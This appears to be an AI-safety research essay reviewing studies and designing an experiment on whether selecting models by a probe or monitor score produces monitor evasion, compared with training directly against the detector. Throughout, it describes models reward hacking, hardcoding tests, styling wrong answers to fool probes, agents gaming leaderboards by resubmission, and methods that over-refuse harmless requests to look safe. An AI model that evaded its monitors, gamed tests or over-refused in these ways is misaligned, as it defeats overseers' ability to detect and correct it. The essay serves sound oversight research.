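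Some scores are too weakly related to misbehaviour for selection to matter in either direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used a score to select from up to 16 candidate outputs, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the selected ones. On reward hacking, using no selection did best or nearly best. The researchers then sorted the candidates into ten bands by score and found that the chance of misalignment varied by less than 10 percentage points between bands. Their theory predicts that selecting by such a score has little effect, yet alignment changed a lot, which suggests that the prompts and the style of the answers mattered more. An experimenter could run the same check on a pool of checkpoints by plotting the true rate of hardcoding against the detector's score before selecting any.

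The closest comparison using a probe is *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project that tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. An exact checker determined whether each answer was correct. A probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers to each of 406 new puzzles raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. A model three times as large gained 8.6 points.

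They then used the same probe as the only reward in 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training step | Probe score | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the two scores separated almost immediately. The model had learned to write in the style of a correct solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock features such as "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. In the model they had trained on correct answers, 12.5% of wrong answers contained at least three of these features. After the second run with the probe as reward, all wrong answers did. This resembles the difference between picking evaders and making them in MacDermott's example.

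The gain of 12 points and the loss of 25 came from different amounts of optimisation pressure. Choosing among 16 answers applies little pressure, while the reward runs continued until the probe score was almost perfect. At step 30 of those runs, the damage was still slight. Without results for much larger pools, or a comparison at matched probe scores, the project can't separate the effect of the kind of optimisation from the effect of the amount.

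A third experiment falls between the two uses. The model wrote eight responses to each puzzle, the probe's scores determined which four were used for training, and the checker supplied the reward. This is direct training because the probe's scores affected which responses changed the weights. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which was too small a gain to be reliable, but the average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Training had moved the model toward a style the probe favored, even though the probe's score wasn't part of the reward.

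The project has not been peer reviewed. The reward experiments used one small model, one task and one training algorithm. The probe detected wrong arithmetic, which the model had no reason to hide. The results therefore show how a probe can fail under pressure, but not how readily a model learns to deceive one.

### Choosing among training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes much closer to the repeated selection a company would use. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Each agent proposed a method for training a small open model, trained it for about half an hour, received its benchmark scores and proposed another method. The agents could read one another's results and reuse their code.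 They could not train on benchmark data, and no weight update used the benchmark scores, so only the training recipe carried over from round to round.

The search score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. Each benchmark's score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. For deception, the benchmarks tested whether a model under pressure would state something that contradicted its beliefs. Another benchmark was hidden from the agents, but Chen and colleagues used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it served as a validation set. The last test, which nobody used for selection in the main experiments, was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns.

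For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also beat the original models in almost every audit. These results suggest that repeated selection mostly didn't find methods that looked good only on the search benchmarks, even though scoring roughly 150 methods per failure made that possible.

For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. The second failure is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

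| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit came by the middle level of selection. From the middle to the top level, the search score kept rising, but the deception audit result stayed the same within its error. This pattern could mean that the extra selection favored only noise and benchmark-specific tricks. It could also mean that small models can't get much safer, or that more selection keeps helping, but slowly. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

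Searching on only one benchmark produced a much clearer failure. On prompt injection, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark that guided the search. On the two related benchmarks left out of the search, it achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on one of them. A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, gave a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, searched on different benchmarks. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change for each team's winning method was close to zero on the benchmarks the team had not seen.

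This is the best existing evidence that selection alone can produce a good score without a general improvement in behaviour. It isn't quite evidence of evasion, because the models may really have stopped misbehaving in the situations the benchmark covered, but not elsewhere, and nothing suggests that they concealed anything. Still, a company that sees only the one score would miss the remaining misbehaviour, much as it would with evasion.

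In the jailbreak experiment, selection also turned up methods that looked safe because they made a model refuse too many harmless requests. These methods scored far higher than the rest on two of the three benchmarks, and only a separate check kept them out. The researchers also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the only kind of cheating that ever worked, and one resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard.

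In other runs, Petri guided the search, so the audit was no longer a held-out test. Agents used Petri for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5 used it to choose training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that checkpoint scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected candidates that showed more awareness of being tested, which blocks one obvious form of evasion.

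Even the main experiments fall short of testing selection alone in two ways. They measured misbehaviour only with benchmarks and audits, so a model that lied only in situations none of these covered would have counted as improved. They also didn't compare selection with direct training on the same scores or with picking methods at random, so the results can't show how much selection contributed to any misbehaviour the tests missed.

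### What reused test sets suggest

MacDermott is optimistic about validation partly because of experience in ordinary machine learning, where researchers have used the same public test sets to choose among models for years. Two studies from 2019 measured how much harm this had done.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The models kept nearly the same order, and a gain on an old test set usually came with a larger gain on the new one, whereas overfitting to the old test sets should have made later gains shrink on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were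 probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, but their scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting, even though contestants had an incentive to tune their entries to the visible scores.

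Both studies suggest that repeated selection does less damage in practice than the worst-case bounds allow. But they compare one labelled sample with another, and the labels in both samples are meant to be correct, whereas a solution that a probe scores as clean may still be hardcoded. If a model evaded the probe equally well on old and new problems, neither this kind of comparison nor Thresholdout would detect it.

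The test sets also differ in size. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a classifier with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used had about 200 examples on average, which gives a standard error of about 3 points at the same accuracy. Chance therefore has a much larger effect on which model scores highest. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a single benchmark, large gains on one test also did not appear on related ones, contrary to the pattern that Recht and colleagues found. The related benchmarks differed more from the original than the new photographs did, but a developer worried about deception needs the gains to carry over to situations at least that different.

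Training also doesn't reward image classifiers for wrong answers that look right. The coding company's visible tests do reward hardcoding throughout training, so ordinary training can keep producing hardcoded solutions in new forms. A detector used for selection removes only the forms it recognises.

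## What experiment would separate selection from direct training?

Researchers have proposed parts of this experiment, but apparently not all of it. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists open questions he would like someone to answer. One is how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. Another is whether training against a fixed probe would prevent him from fitting a new one to the finished model.

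To test whether evasion depends on the probe's gradient, an experimenter could train two copies of a model against the same probe, with the probe's score in the reward for one copy and in the loss for the other. If both copies hid the same amount of misbehaviour at the same probe score, keeping the gradient out of training would only slow evasion.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same comparison, made at the interpretability company Goodfire using reinforcement learning on a task where models could cheat. When the gradient passed through the probe's score, the original probe became much less accurate, even in runs where the cheating stopped. It stayed largely reliable when the gradient did not pass through the score. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept in most settings. These results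 partly answer both of Nanda's questions, but Wong and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward was enough to shift a probe's readings, so the outcome probably depends on the probe and the task.

A commenter on Nanda's post guessed that using a probe in the reward could do more harm than backpropagating through it, because backpropagation will most likely break only that probe, while reinforcement learning may teach a model to evade many. Testing this guess requires detectors that play no part in the training.

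*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* raises the problem that detectors kept for evaluation may fail in the same cases as those used in training. A commenter suggested training against one of the detection methods that researchers have tried on an auditing benchmark. The experimenter would then measure how much less the model misbehaves, and how much worse all the other methods get at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

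The benchmark is probably *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The proposal would show whether a held-out detector is still useful after direct training. Part of the answer is already known from Aether's experiment with six detectors on the hardcoding task and from *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025). Wehner and Fritz trained models against some probes for toxic text and held out others. Probes fitted after training again detected toxicity with high accuracy, and training against a varied set of probes brought little extra benefit.

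Neither proposal includes selection. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) argues that developers favour the kinds of misalignment a monitor misses when they patch the problems it reveals or use its results to choose training methods and architectures, even if they never train against it. The paper does not measure this effect.

### A pool that no detector has touched

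The design that follows is a synthesis of these proposals and the experiments described earlier. Its numbers are illustrative.

The coding company starts with one small model and 20 training recipes. It trains the model with each recipe five times, using a different random seed each time to change the order of the data, and saves ten checkpoints per run. That gives 100 runs and 1,000 models. No detector may influence this pool, so the company must not drop a recipe because earlier models trained with it looked suspicious, or adjust the task until a probe works well on it.

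Before it runs any detector, the company runs the hidden tests on all 1,000 models' solutions and records the results as ground truth. It can then work out what one-shot selection should produce from the pool, as MacDermott's argument requires, and look for evaders among the rejected models. The company must not use the hidden tests in any later choice, a rule that is easy to break. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that detects computer intrusions, found four systems whose developers had used the test labels directly in selection.

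Hardcoding also has to earn the model a higher test score than honest solutions would. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who classify a reward on a model's reasoning as aligned with, unrelated to or in conflict with the reward on its output. They found that only conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor. If the company's model could solve every problem honestly, a clean detector score and a high test score would not conflict. All the methods would then look safe, and the experiment could not show whether selection produces evasion.

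### Six ways to get a model

The company now produces models in six ways, or arms.

| Arm | How the company gets its model | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks any model from the pool | The hardcoding and drift that ordinary training causes |
| Detector score | Picks the model that the detector flags least | The effect of selection |
| Shuffled score | Does the same after swapping the scores of comparable models | The effect of the procedure without information about individual models |
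| Behavioural test | Picks the model that hardcodes least on a separate set of hidden tests | The effect of selecting for good behaviour without the detector |
| Detector in the reward | Trains with a penalty for suspicious solutions | The effect of direct training without a gradient through the detector |
| Gradient through the detector | Adds the detector's score to the loss | The effect of direct training with that gradient |

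The company should shuffle the scores within groups, for example among checkpoints saved after the same number of training steps, because shuffling all the scores together would be equivalent to choosing at random. If the detector tends to give late checkpoints cleaner scores, the shuffled arm will favour late checkpoints as often as the detector arm does, but it won't favour any particular model among them. The difference between the shuffled and random arms then measures the effect of preferring late checkpoints, and the difference between the detector and shuffled arms measures the added effect of the detector's information about individual models.

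The experiment includes a behavioural arm because selecting for good behaviour may raise the detector's miss rate even if nobody consults the detector. A model that rarely hardcodes may do so only in the least obvious cases. Suppose the average model in the pool hardcodes 40% of its solutions and the detector misses 36% of those. In each arm, the company selects a model that hardcodes 15% of its solutions, but the detector misses 45% of the hardcoded solutions in the behavioural arm and 60% in the detector arm. Only the difference between 45% and 60% would be evidence that using the detector favoured hidden hardcoding over visible hardcoding.

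The two direct training arms should reuse the pool's starting model, recipes and seeds, so that each run has a counterpart in the pool that differs only in having no detector penalty. When the company has several reward-trained runs, it has to pick among them at random, because keeping the cleanest would add selection to direct training.

The probe also has to read the same thing in every arm. Fel and colleagues point out that a probe can read the activations of the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, or a separate model that processes the same text. A gradient can change the activations the probe reads only if they belong to the model in training, so the probe should read each candidate's own activations in every arm. With a language-model monitor, which reads finished text, the experiment would have five arms and no gradient arm, because an ordinary gradient can't pass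 through the discrete choice of words.

Finally, the company should fit the probe once and keep it fixed. Nanda worries more about training that refits its probe every 100 steps or so, because this may produce a model that no probe can read. In an experiment on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues compared continuously updated probes with a fixed direction in a frozen copy of the starting model. At equal usefulness, the models trained with the fixed direction were less harmful and easier to monitor. Refitting the probe between rounds of selection might cause the same problem, but a separate experiment should test that.

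### What to hold equal

No obvious unit measures the optimisation pressure of both picking one model out of 50 and training against a probe for 400 steps. Schulz calls a rigorous comparison of optimisation pressure an open problem, and he was comparing only two kinds of reinforcement learning. The company can match the arms on gain in detector score, divergence from the starting model or compute, and each choice gives a different comparison.

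| Held equal | What the company can then ask | What can still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in detector score | How much hardcoding is left behind an equally clean score? | Selection may never reach the scores at which direct training does the most harm |
| Divergence from the starting model | Does training against the detector do more damage than the same amount of ordinary change? | Divergence misses changes inside the model and some changes in its text |
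| Compute | What does a company get for its budget? | A method can look safe only because it is slow |

The gain in detector score is closest to what a developer cares about, since the developer sees the score and must decide how much to trust it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared by proxy score than by divergence.

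The gain must exclude luck, however. Suppose a detector is run on 300 solutions from each model, and the share it flags averages 29%, with a standard deviation of six percentage points between models. If these scores are normally distributed, the detector will flag about 16% of the solutions from the best of 50 models. On 300 fresh problems, that model's flag rate will rise to about 18%, because part of its original advantage was measurement noise. The company should therefore compare it with a reward-trained model that also has a flag rate of 18%, which it can look for by varying the size of the penalty.

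The two methods can be compared only over the range of flag rates that selection can reach. Direct training can bring the flag rate close to zero, but for selection to reach 1% in this example, the company would need more than 100 million models from the same pool, assuming the scores stay normally distributed that far out. Direct training may do little damage within the range that selection can reach. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's project, using the probe as a reward had done only slight damage by the time the probe score had risen a few points.

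Matching on divergence controls for how far each model has moved from the start. Ordinary training can make a probe fail, so a reward-trained model that has moved twice as far as the selected one may evade the probe more for that reason alone. Divergence here compares the text that two models produce, unlike the quantity calculated earlier from the number of candidates, which measures how selection changes the odds of getting each model. The winner of a one-shot selection has moved only as far as ordinary training took it, so the company would look for a reward-trained model that has moved equally far.

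But two methods can produce the same divergence under different amounts of pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains why divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. A change unrelated to the score adds divergence without improving anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) adds that divergence has to be estimated from limited samples, which is difficult for long text. Its experiments found large differences in answer length that the estimates did not reflect. The problem is worse in the gradient arm, where a model's activations can move away from a probe while its text stays exactly the same, as the pair of cancelling matrices showed. The divergence would then be zero even though the probe had stopped working.

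Compute is the easiest quantity to match and the most useful for planning. If the company uses 50 runs of 400 steps for selection, it has 20,000 steps for direct training. It could do 50 runs of ordinary length with the penalty, or a single very long run. The long run would test the critic's objection, in the forum post *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, that reward penalties looked safe only because the runs were short. The critic adds that weak pressure against lying could even do harm, because it gives the model more time to explore before the lying disappears.

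Arms matched on compute can still differ in how often they use the detector. One-shot selection from 50 models with 300 solutions each requires 15,000 detector scores, while a single reward-trained run of the length that Wong and colleagues used requires 102,400. If the reward arm turned out worse at equal compute, the cause could be either that detector scores changed its weights or that it used the detector more often.

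The company therefore needs all three comparisons, preferably plotted as curves over whole training runs rather than made at single matched points. If the reward and gradient arms show the same amount of undetected hardcoding at each detector score but reach those scores at different speeds, the critic is right that one method is a slower version of the other. If the amounts differ at the same score, the two methods fail in different ways.

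### Choosing among checkpoints

The arms so far treat all candidates alike, but checkpoints, hyperparameters and data mixtures differ in ways that could produce a false result. The company should analyse each type separately.

Checkpoints from one run share a history and differ mainly in how long they were trained. In the unmonitored runs of *Steering RL Training*, cheating rose steeply within 200 steps, so a company using a detector that works well will pick a checkpoint from before the rise. That model hardcodes very little, but it also solves fewer problems, and the company could have got much the same model by stopping training early. *Where the Numbers Come From* reports a related case, in which choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss picked the first one evaluated for six of the simpler models in the audit.

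The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues first used simple probes that averaged activations over the whole response or read only the last token. These probes were very sensitive to length, and models easily evaded them as their responses grew longer during training. Late checkpoints could therefore look clean because their responses were longer, even if they still hardcoded. They switched to a probe that scores individual tokens and combines the scores using learned weights, which was much less sensitive to length.

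To control for the stage of training, the company can choose among different runs at the same step, such as all 100 models saved at step 200, then repeat this at step 400. Within a single run, it can pair each selected checkpoint with a random one that solves about as many problems honestly. If the selected checkpoint's advantage disappears in both comparisons, the detector was mostly measuring how long the model had trained.

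### Choosing among hyperparameters

Settings such as the learning rate determine how far training moves a model from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, without a penalty on this divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so a run twice as long would produce about four times the divergence. A recipe that moves the model further makes it more likely that the model learns hardcoding and that the probe drifts.

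Together, these effects can lead an aggressive setting to produce a model that hardcodes far more than one trained with a cautious setting but still gets a cleaner score, because the probe no longer works on it. The late checkpoint in the earlier example of drift had the same problem.

The control is a second run with the same settings and seed, but with the reward based on a full set of tests instead of a few visible ones, so that hardcoding can't increase it. The company then runs the original probe on both models, using the same prepared examples of honest and hardcoded code. If the probe has lost as much accuracy on the control model, the settings caused the drift. The company should also compare each selected model with random models that are about equally far from the starting model.

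Five runs of one setting that differ only in their seed are closely related, so the company has to shuffle and resample whole settings rather than individual runs. If it treated 100 runs on 20 settings as 100 independent cases, it would greatly overestimate how strong its evidence was.

### Choosing among data mixtures

A change in the data can remove misbehaviour or remove the examples that make misbehaviour easy to detect. Suppose 2% of the company's training solutions are hardcoded. Half of these have a comment such as "just return the expected value", and half have none. Removing the commented half may teach the model to hardcode without commenting on it. A text monitor would then give the new mixture a better score than the original, even if the model hardcodes as often as before.

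*AuditBench* provides evidence that the training recipe affects how visible a behaviour is. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted behaviours in some models with synthetic documents and in others with demonstrations, then trained the models not to confess. Auditors had more success with the models trained on documents, and stronger training against confession made the models harder to audit. A developer who used audit results to choose among these recipes would tend to choose demonstrations, but every model in the collection has a hidden behaviour.

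That makes the collection an easy place to begin. It has an average of four models per behaviour, so an experimenter could select the one on which a given auditing tool performs worst, then test other tools on it. This would measure how far selection favours hidden forms of a behaviour, without any new training. It couldn't measure the benefit of selection, since the pool would first need comparable models that do not misbehave.

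The company can make four mixtures from its own data by independently keeping or removing the commented and the uncommented examples. Replacing the removed examples with honest solutions to the same problems keeps the mixtures equal in size and difficulty. If selection mainly rewards good behaviour, the mixture with neither kind of example should win. If it mainly rewards concealment, the mixture that lacks only the commented examples should do almost as well, and the hidden tests will show that its models still hardcode.

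Even if a mixture contains no bad examples, the company can't assume it is clean. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let a model learn to cheat, removed the cheating from its outputs and trained another model on the rest. The new model still cheated, perhaps because the remaining text carried traces of the first model's habits. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy that arose from the overall pattern in a preference dataset, not from any single example, and methods that changed only the data or the loss failed to control it. Each mixture therefore needs its own models and ground truth.

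### One choice or many rounds

The second factor in the design is how often the company selects and what it carries forward. It can choose once from the pool, spend several rounds using the scores to write new recipes, or continue training from each round's winner.

The closest existing study of selection over many rounds concerns computer programs, not models. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models write fast code for a graphics processor. In every round a model revised the current best program, and the new version replaced the old one only if it scored better on a set of measured configurations. The language models' weights never changed. Gallego kept one further configuration out of the search and measured it once at the end.

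In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations, but in 16 the gain did not carry over to the new configuration. Gallego examined each failure. Nine programs contained code tuned to the measured configurations, two gave wrong answers outside them, and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data. The last two were harmless cases in which the hardware left no room for improvement. One program, whose change the model had described as a fast path for "the benchmark case", ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the new one.

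Gallego's study shows that such gaming can happen without weight updates or instructions to cheat. Gallego attributes it to selection pressure alone, but the models also received detailed feedback on every configuration, and a model that knows what the benchmark measures might specialise on its first attempt, before any selection. Repeating the experiment with programs kept or discarded at random would show how much selection contributed.

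The coding company should separate these causes too. In the main experiment, a fixed rule would produce each new set of recipes, such as making small random changes to the best two. In a separate version, a language model would write the recipes after reading the scores. The shuffled arm is most useful in this version, because the writer responds as usual to a full set of scores that belong to other models. Any improvement in this arm comes from the writer's general knowledge or from the extra attempts.

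The recipe writer must not know what the hidden tests contain. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the configuration meant for the final check, and some of the winning programs had special code for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, all four cases of special code disappeared. Hidden tests should also vary in ways that nobody can list in advance. If there are only three possible settings, a program can have a branch for each, but it can't have one for every integer the company might ask it to factor.

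The three procedures can have equal budgets in several respects at once.

| Procedure | Rounds | Models per round | Steps per model per round | Total steps | Steps behind the final model | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot selection | 1 | 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Repeated selection of recipes | 5 | 10 | 400 | 20,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Continuation from the winner's weights | 5 | 50 | 80 | 20,000 | 400 | 250 |

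Without the shorter rounds, continuation would produce a model with 2,000 steps of training, and the company couldn't distinguish accumulated evasion from accumulated drift. The remaining difference is that continuation involves five times as many detector scores. A smaller version with ten models per round would remove that difference but make compute unequal.

Applying each procedure to all four selection arms gives 12 conditions, in addition to the two kinds of direct training. The four one-shot conditions need no training beyond the pool. The company can draw 50 of the 100 runs at random, apply each selection rule to the recorded scores, put the runs back and draw again. The other eight selection conditions need new runs because the company's earlier choices affect what it trains in later rounds.

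*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that rejecting models early in training probably works better than rejecting them at the end, because a weak model is less able to fool the detector. Continuation also allows a test of this. The company could select once at step 80, train the winner normally to step 400, and compare it with a model selected at step 400. If early selection left less undetected hardcoding, a developer could get much of the benefit with a fraction of the compute, since only the winner would need full training.

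### What each hypothesis predicts

The predictions below are about the detector's miss rate, the share of hardcoded solutions it fails to flag. Unless a cell gives another comparison, they are relative to the miss rate on the starting model. The hypotheses simplify positions described earlier, and some could be true together.

| Hypothesis | Random choice | Shuffled score | Detector score | Behavioural test | Detector in the reward | Gradient through the detector |
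|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only sorts existing models | Little change | Little change | Rises once, by the amount the pool predicts, and hardly at all in later rounds | Little change | Rises a lot | Rises a lot |
| Selection is slow training | Little change | Little change | Small rise at first, then a climb towards the reward arm, fastest with continuation | Little change | Rises a lot | Rises a lot, and soonest |
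| Drift explains the misses | Rises | Rises | Rises as much as with shuffled scores | Rises | Rises as much as in ordinary training at equal divergence | Rises as much as in ordinary training at equal divergence |
| Early direct training improves behaviour | Little change | Little change | Rises somewhat, with more hardcoding left than in the reward arm | Little change | May rise a lot, but hardly any hardcoding remains | Uncertain |
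| Selection is harmless | Any level | Same as random choice at the same stage of training | No higher than with shuffled scores after any number of rounds, and less hardcoding | Same as with detector scores | Rises a lot in at least one direct training arm | Rises a lot in at least one direct training arm |

MacDermott's position matches the hypothesis that selection only sorts, and the view of the commenter on Sharkey's post matches the hypothesis that selection is slow training. Both hypotheses predict a modest rise in evasion after one round of selection, so the company has to look at later rounds to distinguish them.

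The table covers only the miss rate, and a higher miss rate doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous. In the earlier example, the average model in the pool hardcoded 40% of the time with a 36% miss rate, so 14% of its solutions were hardcoded and undetected. The model selected using the detector had a 60% miss rate but hardcoded only 15% of the time, so only 9% of its solutions were hardcoded and undetected. Selection made the detector less reliable but still gave the company a better model. The danger is that the company might keep trusting the detector as if it still missed only 36% of hardcoded solutions.

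For selection to be harmless in the strict sense of the last row, choosing by detector score should therefore reduce hardcoding compared with the shuffled arm, without making the remaining hardcoding harder to detect. A good final model alone would not show this. Both results should hold after one choice, after several rounds of new recipes, and after continued training from the winners. They should also hold separately for checkpoints, hyperparameters and data mixtures. The company would need enough runs to rule out a meaningful increase in how hard the remaining hardcoding is to detect.

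Even then, the result would count only if direct training defeated the same detector on the same task. If models stayed honest in every arm, the detector might be too good to evade, or the task might offer too little reward for hardcoding. Since Cundy and Gleave's results depended sharply on the detector's catch rate, the company should run the experiment with at least one detector that direct training defeats easily and one that it rarely defeats. If selection proved harmless with the weak detector, that would be much stronger evidence for MacDermott's view than the same result with the strong one.

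## How can evasion be told apart from good behaviour, drift and luck?

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 16% of the solutions from the cleanest of 50 models, compared with an average of 29% across the pool. Better behaviour, luck, drift and evasion can each account for part of that 13-point gap, and the coding company can measure them one at a time. The figures for the company are again illustrative.

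### Did the model behave better?

The company begins with the hidden tests. They show that the selected model hardcodes 30% of its solutions, compared with 40% for the average model. The detector normally catches 64% of hardcoded solutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, so for a model that hardcodes 30% of the time it should flag

0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.05 ≈ 23%

Better behaviour therefore explains the fall from 29% to 23%, and the other seven points need a different explanation.

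A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't always mean a model behaves well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models that became much less harmful after training against probes for harmful text. In the chosen checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests, and a large share were disrupted text. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A coding model that writes broken programs can also have a low hardcoding rate, so the company also has to record how many problems each model solves honestly.

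### Was the score lucky?

Next, the company runs the detector on the model's solutions to fresh problems. In the earlier example, the flag rate rose to 18%, so two of the 13 points were due to luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that this bias comes from selecting and evaluating on the same data and doesn't depend on any model training. One-shot selection is therefore fully subject to it.

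The bias can be as large as the gap between one record score and the next. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record there rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. To check their correction, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

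Repeated selection on a small set of problems can inflate scores much more. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep a rewrite if it scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out problems when selection used 16 problems, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused problems removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The company would need far more than 64 fresh problems to measure two points of luck.

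A lucky winner may also distort later rounds, because a real improvement then has to beat the winner's inflated score. Drawing new selection problems every round avoids this, although it didn't increase the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

### Does the low score belong to the recipe or to one run?

Testing on fresh problems removes the luck of which problems were sampled, but luck in training remains. The selected model may have learned an unusual way of hardcoding because its training data happened to come in a particular order. To check for this, the company repeats the same training recipe with new random seeds and takes the first two measurements again on each new model.

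If most of the new models also get cleaner scores than expected given how much they hardcode, the recipe tends to produce evasion, and a developer who selects repeatedly would spread that evasion by reusing it. If none of them does, the selected model may have been a rare accident, which matters mainly to a developer who releases that model or continues training from its weights.

It is easier to show with a few seeds that a recipe produces evaders than that it doesn't. If a recipe produces evaders half the time, five new runs have a 3% chance of containing none. If it produces them one time in five, the chance is 33%.

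How much results vary between seeds depends on what the company measures. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, models trained with different seeds often ended up either cheating heavily or hardly at all. The loss of probe accuracy can vary much less. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) made the same safety update with three different seeds, and the median change in the probes' AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

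### Would ordinary training have done the same?

On fresh problems, the detector flags 18% of the selected model's solutions instead of the expected 23%. If its false alarm rate is still 5%, it must be missing about 52% of the hardcoded solutions instead of the usual 36%.

The company measures drift with the random arm, using only models saved at the same training step. If the detector misses 44% of these models' hardcoded solutions, drift explains half of the 16-point rise and eight points remain. The shuffled and behavioural arms make the comparison stricter.

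Published results on drift vary too much for the company to adopt a figure from them. Duan trained probes on two models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of routine update to the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 43% of tests after fine-tuning with small added sets of weights, but in only about 2% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Across all updates, it fell by that much in 57% of tests of probes for private information and 8% of tests of probes for refusals.

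*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concludes from earlier work that tools trained on a base model often work on the chat model made from it, with exceptions. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs it tested.

The rule for choosing the baseline checkpoint also matters. *Where the Numbers Come From*, which audited software that detects computer intrusions, mainly used the last saved checkpoint because that involves no selection. When it chose checkpoints by validation loss, graph neural networks had a large advantage over the alternatives, but at the last checkpoint of the same training runs, the averages were much closer. If the coding company's model was saved halfway through training, the last checkpoint would be a poor baseline because it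 would have had more time to drift.

### Where did the detector go wrong?

If the selected models still have a higher miss rate than the baseline, the company can investigate why, first by repeating Taufeeque and colleagues' test, which compares the probe's readings of the same text in the selected and original models. Suppose the probe catches 48% of the hardcoded solutions in the selected model's activations. If it catches 64% of the same solutions in the original model's activations, the activations have changed. If it catches 48% in both, the text has changed. The baseline models need the same test.

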